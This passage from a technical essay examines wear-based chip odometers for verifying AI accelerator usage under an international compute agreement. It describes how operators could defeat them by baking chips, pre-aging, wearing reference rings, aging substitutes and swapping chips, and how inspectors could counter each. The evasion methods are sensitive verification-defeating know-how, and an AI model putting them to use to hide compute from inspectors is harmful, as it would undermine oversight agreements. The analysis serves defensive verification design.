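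Soldering or desoldering a chip can also anneal the rings and erase wear unintentionally, as Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues note in a 2024 paper. They propose pre-stressing the rings while the chip is still part of the wafer, but an accelerator later goes through several hot assembly steps that could anneal them. Its baseline reading should therefore come after assembly, and the operator would have to report any later repair that involved soldering.

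Someone who can apply a high voltage to the pre-stressed rings could also defeat the defense by heating the chip and then wearing the rings out again, so the manufacturer would have to disable that access permanently at the factory. This design is for future chips. *Silicon Dating* reported in 2020 that its researchers knew of no system that included any aging-detection hardware.

### Improved monitors

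The 2022 rings were poorly suited to this purpose because BTI dominated their aging even when they were running. *Improving the Tamper-Aware Odometer Concept by Enhancing Dynamic Stress Operation* (2023) addresses how to get a more distinct signal from running rings. The 2024 paper introduced True-HCD, the ring that ages mainly through HCD.

imec also needed a faster way to heat its rings. The hot plates used in chip testing can take hours to settle at a new temperature. Diaz-Fortuny, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Complete Recovery of Circuit Degradation by Annealing With On-Chip Heaters*, built heaters into the silicon that could raise the local temperature by 300 degrees in milliseconds. The version in the 2024 paper has 29 strips of resistive silicon between the rings. In a thermal simulation, the temperature varied by no more than 1 degree between strips.

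The researchers used these heaters to anneal 130 ordinary rings and 156 True-HCD rings over about 46 days of testing. They stressed each ring for 3,000 seconds, then heated it at one of 13 temperatures from 25 to 325 °C for up to 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). The table shows the largest share of the slowdown that heat removed.

| Voltage during stress | Ordinary rings | True-HCD rings |
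|---|---|---|
| 1.2 volts | All | All |
| 1.8 volts | Over 95% | About 65% |
| 2.4 volts | Over 95% | 25–30% |

HCD therefore resists heat only after severe stress. True-HCD rings stressed at 0.9 volts, the normal voltage for this process, also recovered almost completely. Although HCD barely fades at room temperature, an operator who could heat the chip enough might erase the HCD from ordinary use along with the BTI. The experiment could not show whether longer service would leave more permanent damage than 3,000 seconds did.

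de Jong, Salm and Schmitz, in *Towards understanding recovery of hot-carrier induced degradation*, also found that heat repairs hot-carrier damage. They annealed worn n-type transistors in nitrogen, and the recovery sped up with temperature in the way they would expect if hydrogen were returning to the broken bonds. Their experiments included 400 °C, the temperature at which the manufacturer had originally annealed the transistors.

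The 2024 results also show a difficulty with pre-stressed rings. Ordinary rings stressed at 1.2 volts lost more than 45 percent of their slowdown at room temperature, and all of it above 150 °C. Rings stressed at 2.4 volts resisted mild heating much better. Gentle heat might therefore erase much of the light wear from normal use while changing a heavily pre-stressed ring only a little. That small change could still be measurable, because on a ring 24 percent slower than new, losing a hundredth of the slowdown raises the frequency by about 0.3 percent, which is 20 times the reading noise in IBM's servers. But the inspector would have to know very accurately how far the ring should have recovered without tampering. Rings pre-stressed at several voltages would help, since each recovers at its own rate.

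Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues extended their measured recovery curves to ten years, more than 30,000 times as long as the longest experiment. They suggest using the curves to estimate a chip's age. A chip at 75 °C recovers more slowly than one at 150 °C. A busy accelerator runs hotter than an idle one, so its pre-stressed rings would recover somewhat faster. The inspector would have to allow for this before concluding that somebody had baked the chip.

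Severe stress could also protect the record of use. *Secure chip odometers using intentional controlled aging* (Akkaya, Erbagci and Mai, 2018) had already proposed odometers that are deliberately worn under controlled conditions. Combined with imec's findings, this suggests a sensor that stresses its own ring at a raised voltage for a short, fixed time in every hour of computing. At least a third of a True-HCD ring's slowdown remained after the strongest heating when the ring had been stressed at 1.8 volts, a voltage that chips on imec's process already have for their external connections. After such heating, the sensor would show too few hours, but the chip could not pass as unused. Nobody seems to have tested such a sensor in an accelerator.

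### Overclocking

Overclocking means running a chip faster than its rated speed, usually by raising the supply voltage. It matters to an inspector because the chip does more work per hour and because the higher voltage also speeds up wear. With a voltage exponent of 3, running at 10 percent above normal voltage increases the BTI shift by a third, the same increase as running 4.2 times as many hours at normal voltage. An operator accused of hiding the extra hours might reply that the chips had only been overclocked.

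A separate HCD reading could test that reply. If HCD had the same voltage exponent and a time exponent of 0.5, overclocking would also increase it by a third, while 4.2 times the hours would double it. Diaz Fortuny, Saraza Canflanca and colleagues applied imec's odometer to this problem in *Demonstration of Chip Overclock Detection by Employing Tamper-Aware Odometer Technology* (2024). How well the method would work on an accelerator depends on the constants of its manufacturing process. If HCD's voltage exponent were 7.5 instead of 3, both histories would leave practically the same pair of readings.

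### Heating a packaged accelerator

imec heated bare silicon. An accelerator such as the H100 is a package in which the processor sits next to stacks of DRAM, with solder joints, plastics and a circuit board that all have to survive the same temperature. Common lead-free solder melts at around 220 °C, so three days at 300 °C would probably destroy the package. Twelve hours at 200 °C would not melt the solder, but could still damage the joints and plastics.

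The memory has lower operating limits. Manufacturers typically rate DRAM for use at up to 85 °C, or 95 °C if the chip refreshes its data more often. These limits are for memory that has to hold data, so they don't show what temperature would ruin it while it is switched off. Semiconductor Digest reports that flash memories can't tolerate the long, hot bake needed to repair their wear. Flash works differently from DRAM, so this is only weak evidence about stacked memory. No accelerator maker seems to have published a test of how well its packages withstand a long bake, and the results may differ between models.

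The package's limits make complete erasure unlikely, but they may not prevent partial erasure. Light wear fades more easily than heavy wear, and removing a fifth of the BTI shift would be enough in the running example. An inspector therefore should not rely on the package's fragility. *Silicon Dating* estimated that undoing five years of memory wear with heat alone would take years, but that estimate was for aging the cells in the opposite direction, not annealing them.

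Heaters inside the chip could avoid the problem by warming only a small area. Semiconductor Digest describes flash memories from the Taiwanese company Macronix that heat worn cells to over 800 °C by passing current through the gate wiring, while the rest of the chip stays cooler. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues suggest using on-chip heaters to extend the useful life of chips in service. If accelerator makers adopted such heaters for reliability, routine maintenance could erase evidence of use. An agreement that relied on wear as evidence would have to ban the heaters or require a trustworthy record of each repair.

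### Wear added before the baseline

Pre-aging takes advantage of how slowly BTI grows on an old chip. If a chip arrives at its baseline reading with the equivalent of five years of wear, another six months at the same stress increases its shift by only about 1.9 percent, because

(5.5/5)^0.2 = 1.019.

The next table applies this to the running example. Like the earlier estimates, it assumes that a ring slows by 3 percent over seven years of continuous use and that wear depends only on computing hours. The last column shows how much the ring's final frequency differs between 30 and 90 percent utilization.

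| Wear before the baseline | Slowdown at the baseline | Difference after six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.34% |
| One month | 1.2% | 0.27% |
| One year | 2.0% | 0.10% |
| Five years | 2.8% | 0.03% |

The random error in comparing two readings was about 0.02 percent with IBM's noise. If everything else were known, the dispute would be easy to settle with a new chip, but after five years of wear the difference would barely exceed the error. Measuring many chips would reduce the random error, though a small mistake about recovery or temperature could still hide a difference of 0.03 percent.

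An operator could add wear without special equipment by using the chips heavily before the agreement takes effect. The chips would lose little performance. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* explains that designers usually leave a margin of 5 to 10 percent so that a chip still works after it has slowed down. If they set the margin for ten years of constant stress, five years of wear would use up 87 percent of it, but the remaining 13 percent would last another five years.

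Pre-aging has to add every kind of wear the inspector can measure. If it added only BTI, the chip's HCD would still be 73 percent larger at 90 percent utilization than at 30 percent. If it also added five years' worth of HCD, the difference would be about 3 percent.

#### Checking a baseline against new chips

The inspector can compare the baseline with the normal range for new chips of the same model. A chip declared new should not show a slowdown of 2 or 3 percent. Manufacturing variation affects how clearly a test can detect such a slowdown, and *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* says a test must separate this variation from aging. A single ring's frequency may be useless here, since it can differ by more than 10 percent between new chips. The gap between a stressed and a protected ring on the same chip varies much less.

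Suppose that gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 percent among new chips. Five years of wear would move it by five to six standard deviations, enough to stand out on a single chip. One month of wear would move it by about 2.5 standard deviations, which a few new chips in a thousand would reach by chance. But if an operator pre-aged 100 chips by a month each, their average gap would be off by 1.2 percent, with a random error of only 0.05 percent. The reference chips would need to come from the same production batches, have had the same burn-in, and never have been handled by the operator.

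A reading taken at the factory would be better still, because the operator could not have worn the chip before then. A database of original frequencies like the one Kim and colleagues proposed would reveal any wear added between the factory and the inspector's first visit. Odom (2025), in a master's thesis at Auburn University, looks for used SRAM chips without a trusted baseline by analyzing how their cells power on. This method might reveal pre-aging in an accelerator with no factory record, but not if the memory cells had spent equal time holding 0s and 1s.

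None of these checks helps with chips that are openly old. If an operator declares accelerators with five years of service, new use will be as hard to detect from their wear as it is on chips aged on purpose. The inspector could check their purchase dates and past workloads, but would need other evidence of how they are used over the next six months.

#### Wearing the protected ring

An attacker can also falsify a reading by adding wear to the protected ring. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues warned in 2024 that odometers with a reference on the chip are easy to attack this way. Suppose the stressed ring starts 1 percent slower than the protected one, so the count is 100. If use slows the stressed ring by another 0.5 percent, the gap grows to 1.5 percent and the count falls to 67. If the protected ring is then slowed by 0.5 percent too, the count returns to about 100 and the reading no longer shows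 the use.

An inspector could discover this by timing the protected ring against an outside clock, but the effects of temperature and voltage would no longer cancel out. Small changes in supply voltage alone moved the counts in IBM's servers by about 0.6 percent, slightly more than the wear in this example, so the inspector would have to control the supply carefully. imec avoided using a vulnerable reference on the chip. The odometer that de los Santos-Prieto and colleagues proposed might also resist the attack, because it infers both kinds of wear from a single ring.

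### Aging a substitute to fit a history

An operator who wanted to show the inspector a substitute chip would have to give it the wear expected from the declared history. Doing this quickly requires more stress than the original chip had, which changes the balance between the kinds of wear. With the exponents from the overclocking example, a substitute aged in a tenth of the declared time at a 17 percent higher voltage would have the right BTI shift but only half the expected HCD.

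That mismatch would expose a crude imitation. A more careful one might avoid it, because the person aging the chip can choose its temperature and activity as well as its voltage, while the inspector may have only two readings. Other traces would make imitation harder, because the memory cells should also lean in the directions that the declared workload would cause, and the busiest parts of the chip should be the most worn.

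Inspectors can also check how fast the wear fades. The ordinary rings that imec stressed at 1.2 volts for 3,000 seconds lost almost half their slowdown within hours at room temperature. A chip that has been off for a week after years of service should hardly change over a few more hours. If the operator says a chip has been off that long, but two brief readings several hours apart show it speeding up noticeably, someone has probably stressed it recently. This check would miss a substitute chip that had rested for a long time before the inspection.

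A pre-stressed ring would be less helpful for judging a substitute's age. Its recovery roughly follows the logarithm of time, so three years after the factory stress it would have recovered only about 6 percent more than after one year. A small temperature difference could have the same effect.

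## Swapped chips and the conduct of an inspection

An accurate odometer doesn't help if the inspector reads the wrong chip. An operator who has worked one chip hard could replace it with a lightly used chip of the same model. The inspector would then find little wear and wrongly conclude that the operator had used the accelerator lightly.

A recent US criminal case involves a cruder version of this swap. *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer with helping smuggle billions* (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse three people of smuggling servers with advanced AI chips to China. The group allegedly staged thousands of non-working "dummy" servers for inspection after shipping the real ones. Workers allegedly used hair dryers to loosen the labels on the real machines and stuck the labels onto the dummies while surveillance cameras were recording. *Co-founder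 of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) reports that, according to the indictment, one auditor was off-site at entertainment paid for by the company under audit and received photos and videos of the staged servers. One defendant has pleaded guilty, and Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges, according to *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* (Tom's Hardware).

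A wear reading would have exposed those dummies, because only a working chip can produce one. It would not by itself expose a working substitute, so the inspector also needs a way to confirm which chip produced the reading.

### Tying a reading to a chip

A printed serial number is the simplest identifier. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that a few treaties between Washington and Moscow used serial numbers to help detect the diversion of missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also uses them to track nuclear fuel assemblies. But a label is easy to move with a hair dryer. A number stored inside the chip is harder to move, but the inspector usually reads it through firmware, which an operator might alter to report another chip's number.

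A cryptographic signature is stronger evidence. The chip holds a private key, a secret number that never leaves it, and the inspector has the matching public key from an earlier visit. The inspector sends the chip a new random number each time, and the chip signs it with the private key, so the operator can't replay an old answer. The signature should cover the random number and the wear reading together. Otherwise, a substitute chip could supply its own low reading and forward the random number over the network for the original chip to sign.

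A signature can't reliably identify a chip if someone has extracted its private key. Scher and Thiergart identify key extraction as the main security problem for chips that report their own location, since anyone with the key could fake the report. A substitute chip containing the original's key could likewise sign as the original.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that identifies a chip by its random manufacturing differences, so the chip doesn't have to store a key permanently. One common type contains many ring oscillators of the same design. The inspector sends a request, called a challenge, that selects a pair of rings, and the circuit returns 1 or 0 depending on which is faster. The results for many pairs form a pattern that differs from chip to chip and is hard to copy to another.

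#### PUFs also age

Rings in a PUF slow down with use, some more than others. If the faster ring of a pair ages more than its partner, it can become the slower one, and the answer flips. *ARO-PUF*, a 2014 simulation study by Rahman, Forte and colleagues, compared a conventional design with one that resists aging. When the PUF is not in use, added transistors in the resistant design disconnect the inverters from one another and hold their inputs high. This keeps the p-type transistors off, so BTI doesn't build up in them.

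The researchers simulated ten years of aging in 100 chips made in a 90-nanometer process, each with 64 rings and a 32-bit answer. The last two rows of the table give their estimates of what a reliable 128-bit key would require.

| | Conventional PUF | Aging-resistant PUF |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing of the rings | 14.4% | 1.8% |
| Bits that flipped | 32.4% | 7.7% |
| Bits that differ between two chips | About 45% | 49.7% |
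| Bits needed for a 128-bit key | 8,191 | 255 |
| Rings needed for that key | 16,382 | 510 |

With the conventional design, the original chip would differ from its ten-year-old record by about 10 of 32 bits, and a substitute by about 14. If the inspector accepted up to 12 differences, about a quarter of substitutes would pass, assuming the bits are independent. With the resistant design, the original would differ by two or three bits and a substitute by about 16. The inspector could then set the limit at 6 differences, and only about one substitute in 3,000 would pass.

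Longer answers also help. With 1,000 bits, even the conventional design would give about 320 differences for the original and 450 for a substitute, and the substitute's count would vary randomly by about 16. Drift is a bigger problem when the PUF has to produce a private key, because one wrong bit makes the key useless. Error correction can repair the flipped bits, but Rahman and colleagues sized the 8,191-bit code for errors of about 25 percent, less than the 32 percent in their own simulation.

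Much of the drift probably comes early. If the number of flipped bits grew in proportion to BTI, and BTI grew as time to the power of 0.2, more than half of the ten-year total would occur in the first six months. An inspector could limit the problem by recording the PUF after burn-in and updating the record at every visit. Rahman and colleagues left tests on real chips for future work, so their percentages may not apply to an accelerator made with a modern process.

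### Replacements for broken chips

Accelerators break often enough that even an honest operator will have replaced some between visits. AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025) cites a Meta study of its Llama model that found an annual failure rate of 9 percent. At that rate, about 450 of the 10,000 accelerators in the running example would fail in six months. Operators might replace fewer than that, since they can repair some faults.

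Operators also retire working chips when better ones appear. AFP reports that critics of the industry's accounting expect AI chips to last two or three years, while Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six. An operator with 10,000 chips who replaced them at a steady rate would retire about 1,670 in six months if chips lasted three years, or about 830 if they lasted six.

Finding an unfamiliar chip in a server is therefore not evidence of cheating. But an operator could remove 300 overworked chips by reporting them as broken, raising the site's reported failures from 450 to 750, an annual rate of 15 percent. That rate is high, but an inspector can't show that the reports are false using one published rate from another company's workload.

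The inspector also has to account for chips that have left the site, because a chip reported as broken might be in use elsewhere. An operator could also claim to have sold a chip that it had moved to a hidden site. This claim could be plausible because retired chips have legitimate uses. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, older chips should find buyers, though probably not at the prices the industry assumes.

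Baker suggests that inspectors watch the destruction of discarded chips, or that an agreement require storing them until they are obsolete. To preserve wear evidence, the operator should keep every removed chip under seal until the inspector has identified it and read its wear. A dead chip may give no reading, but the operator would need to explain a supposedly dead one that starts normally. The inspector could also record several hundred sealed spares at the first visit, so most replacements would already have a baseline reading.

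### How many chips to check

A small random sample can reveal a large swap. If a share *q* of the chips are substitutes and the inspector recognizes each one with probability *d*, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is approximately

*P* = 1 − (1 − *qd*)ⁿ.

If 300 of 10,000 chips are substitutes, a sample of 100 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If the inspector recognizes a substitute only half the time, the chance of detection falls to about 78 percent. Raising the sample to 200 brings it back to 95 percent.

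At the speed assumed in the running example, 300 chips running without interruption for six months could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice the proposed limit for a training run. About 160 chips could reach the limit in the same time. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting a swap of 160 chips, the inspector would have to check about 190 chips, or 370 if the test recognized only half of the substitutes.

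False alarms make this harder. The next table is for a hypothetical test that flags half of the substitutes but also 2 percent of genuine chips. The inspector accuses the operator if the test flags more than a chosen number of chips.

| Chips sampled | Flagged chips allowed | Chance of accusing an honest operator | Chance of accusing one with 300 substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 87% | 97% |
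| 100 | 5 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 30 | About 1% | About 75% |

A quick test followed by a slower, more accurate one would work better than a limit. In a sample of 200, the quick test would flag about four genuine chips. If the inspector could examine every flagged chip closely enough to clear the genuine ones, one confirmed substitute would be enough evidence, and the chance of finding one would stay near 95 percent.

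These figures are correct only if the test detects or misses each substitute independently of the others. But an operator would probably prepare all the substitutes in the same way, for instance by aging them to match the declared history. If one passed the test, the rest might pass too, and a larger sample would barely help. Testing the sampled chips in several unrelated ways would be more useful than testing more chips in the same way.

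### An inspection from start to finish

Inspectors enroll each chip at the factory, before the operator receives it, by entering its serial number, public key, PUF responses and production batch in a registry. They could instead enroll chips at the data center, but by then the operator has had a chance to swap or pre-age them. Baker outlines a similar duty for states to report the locations and unique identifiers of advanced AI chips to an international organization.

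Every chip needs a baseline reading, even though the inspector will later check only a sample. If the inspector took baseline readings from only 500 of 10,000 chips, the operator could run the secret work on the other 9,500. At ten minutes per chip, measuring all 10,000 would take about 83 hours with 20 instruments. If the manufacturer had already measured the chips after assembly, inspectors could save time by repeating a random sample of those measurements.

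Between visits, seals on the servers and cameras in the halls would help detect swaps. The IAEA uses both to avoid recounting nuclear material. Accelerators are harder to keep sealed than stored uranium because they need attention more often. A site with 10,000 chips, eight to a server, would have 1,250 servers, and 450 randomly distributed failures would force technicians to open about 30 percent of them within six months. Someone would have to record two or three repairs a day, on camera or in person. Stationing inspectors at a site has a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union each sent 30 monitors to live near the other's missile plants.

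On arrival, the inspectors stop all movement of chips and watch the exits, and only then choose which chips to test. Baker lists short notice and random selection among the methods that make cheating harder. The operator shuts down the selected servers for a fixed time, such as 24 hours, so that recovery is comparable between visits. The inspectors disconnect the servers from the network, bring them to the temperature and voltage of the baseline reading, and read each chip at the same interval after power-on. Each chip signs its reading together with a random number supplied by the inspectors.

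This would take up little of the operator's computing time. Even if 100 sampled chips were in 100 different servers, shutting those servers down for a day would idle 800 chips, a loss of 19,200 chip-hours. At the H100 rental price of $2.10 an hour that Princeton CITP gives for December 2025, the lost time would be worth about $40,000. Staff, travel and equipment would add to that. Baker's rough calculations suggest that the direct costs of inspecting AI chips would be lower than or similar to those of IAEA inspections, where "similar" includes anything less than ten times larger. Those calculations don't include wear readings.

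The inspectors then compare the readings with those the declared use should have produced. They can get the expected readings from reference chips of the same batches that ran a known workload in the same hall. Suppose 30 reference chips ran at 30 percent utilization and 30 at 90 percent. If each chip's wear had a random error of 15 percent, each group's average would be accurate to about 2.7 percent. The inspectors could easily distinguish two groups whose wear differed by 25 percent, but not by only 7 percent.

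The reference chips also need protection from tampering. An operator could warm the reference rack slightly, so that a chip running there at 30 percent utilization aged as much as a disputed chip that had worked longer. Both sides should therefore have access to temperature records from that rack and the rest of the hall.

A mismatch can have innocent causes, so the inspectors should first repeat the reading with a second instrument. Then they should confirm the chip's identity, look for signs of baking and check whether a repair or a cooling fault explains the difference. If the mismatch remains, they can test more chips from the same servers and ask the operator to explain it. The registry of declared work helps because it commits the operator to details that others can check. Baker gives the example of Syria, which told the IAEA that it had bought a mineral to shield hospital radiation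 rooms, while the shipping documents gave its use as acid filtration.

An operator might also refuse to provide a chip or explain a reading. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can treat refusal as a procedural violation. Inspectors would then not have to prove from wear alone that the operator had broken the main rule.

### Who has to trust the sensor's maker

Trusting a dedicated odometer requires trusting the company that builds it. A maker working with the operator could design a sensor that stops recording on a secret command. A maker working with the inspector's government could design one that exaggerates use or leaks data. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the main companies in the AI chip supply chain are mostly in the United States and allied countries. Another country might therefore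 doubt that a sensor from these companies was neutral.

To check the hardware, each side could pick random chips from every delivery, remove the outer layers and compare photographs of the circuitry with the agreed design. Baker and colleagues list finding a general method for this comparison as an unsolved research problem. A ring oscillator and a counter are tiny and regular, so they should be easier to check than a whole accelerator. But the parties would also have to examine the power supply, the activity signal and the circuit that signs the reading.

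Both sides may also doubt the inspectors' instruments. Under some nuclear treaties, the host country examines the inspectors' equipment for spying devices, and the inspectors test it against known standards to make sure the host hasn't sabotaged it. To check instruments that measure chip wear, the two sides could jointly seal a few chips of known frequency and measure them before and after each inspection.

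Ansari argues that, as in IAEA verification, tampering with the hardware should be detectable but need not be impossible. An odometer that an expert could disable might still be useful if disabling it left evidence.

### What a reading reveals about confidential work

A single odometer reading shows roughly how much a chip has worked and nothing about the model it ran. Even the amount of work may be sensitive, because a cloud company might not want competitors to know how busy its accelerators are. Readings from many places on the chip would show more, such as whether the work mostly used the arithmetic units or the memory connections.

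The power-on state of SRAM is a greater risk because it can preserve traces of stored data. A cell that has held the same bit for months becomes more likely to power on with the opposite value. If an encryption key or part of a model stayed in the same cells that long, an inspector with the full pattern might recover some of it. The chip could instead report only the number of 1s in each bit position across millions of cells, but the inspector would then have to trust the firmware that counted them.

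An inspection would reveal less if a device that both sides had checked compared the reading with the declared hours and output only whether they were consistent. O'Gara and colleagues list the privacy of chip owners as an open problem for hardware mechanisms in general. But states have accepted intrusive disclosures before. Baker notes that nearly all of them agreed to reveal the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases.

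### Years before new sensors are in place

Only new chips can contain a purpose-built odometer, so an agreement that relied on one would have to wait for them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that deploying them widely enough would take another four years. If development began in late 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread sometime between 2032 and 2034.

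An odometer is simpler than many of those mechanisms, so it might take less time to develop. Deployment would still depend on how fast operators replaced their chips. If accelerators lasted only two or three years, sensors could spread quickly through the stock, but if they lasted six, many chips would lack sensors for much longer. O'Gara and colleagues conclude from such lead times that research on hardware mechanisms can't wait until policymakers need them. Ansari adds that these mechanisms are easiest to introduce while chip production remains concentrated in a few companies, and that this period may end before the mechanisms are ready.

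### Adding wear to logs and power records

Where power records are complete and trustworthy, measuring chip wear adds little to an estimate of total use. Suppose a busy accelerator draws 700 watts and an idle one 100. Ignoring cooling and other equipment, the site in the running example would average 2.8 megawatts at 30 percent utilization and 6.4 megawatts at 90 percent. A meter could tell these two levels apart far more easily than any odometer. Cloud companies also have billing records, which Ansari says already include chip-hours and power draw. Their customers may hold matching invoices, so falsifying these records could require several accomplices.

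Wear matters more when those records have a gap, and how much it helps depends on the gap's size. If the power meter failed for one month and the operator ran every accelerator at full load throughout, the hidden work would total about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for seven training runs at the proposed limit. But average utilization over the six months would rise only from 30 to 42 percent. Even if the chips aged only while computing, BTI would be just 7 percent larger, and a small error in the assumed temperature could hide that difference. HCD would be 18 percent larger, which a dedicated sensor with good reference chips might detect.

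The same month would be much easier to investigate if the operator had used the 2,000 accelerators declared as new spares. Running continuously, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. By the earlier estimate, each would slow by about 0.18 percent, roughly nine times the random error in comparing two readings. If a log listed those chips as switched off, it would conflict with the measurements on every chip.
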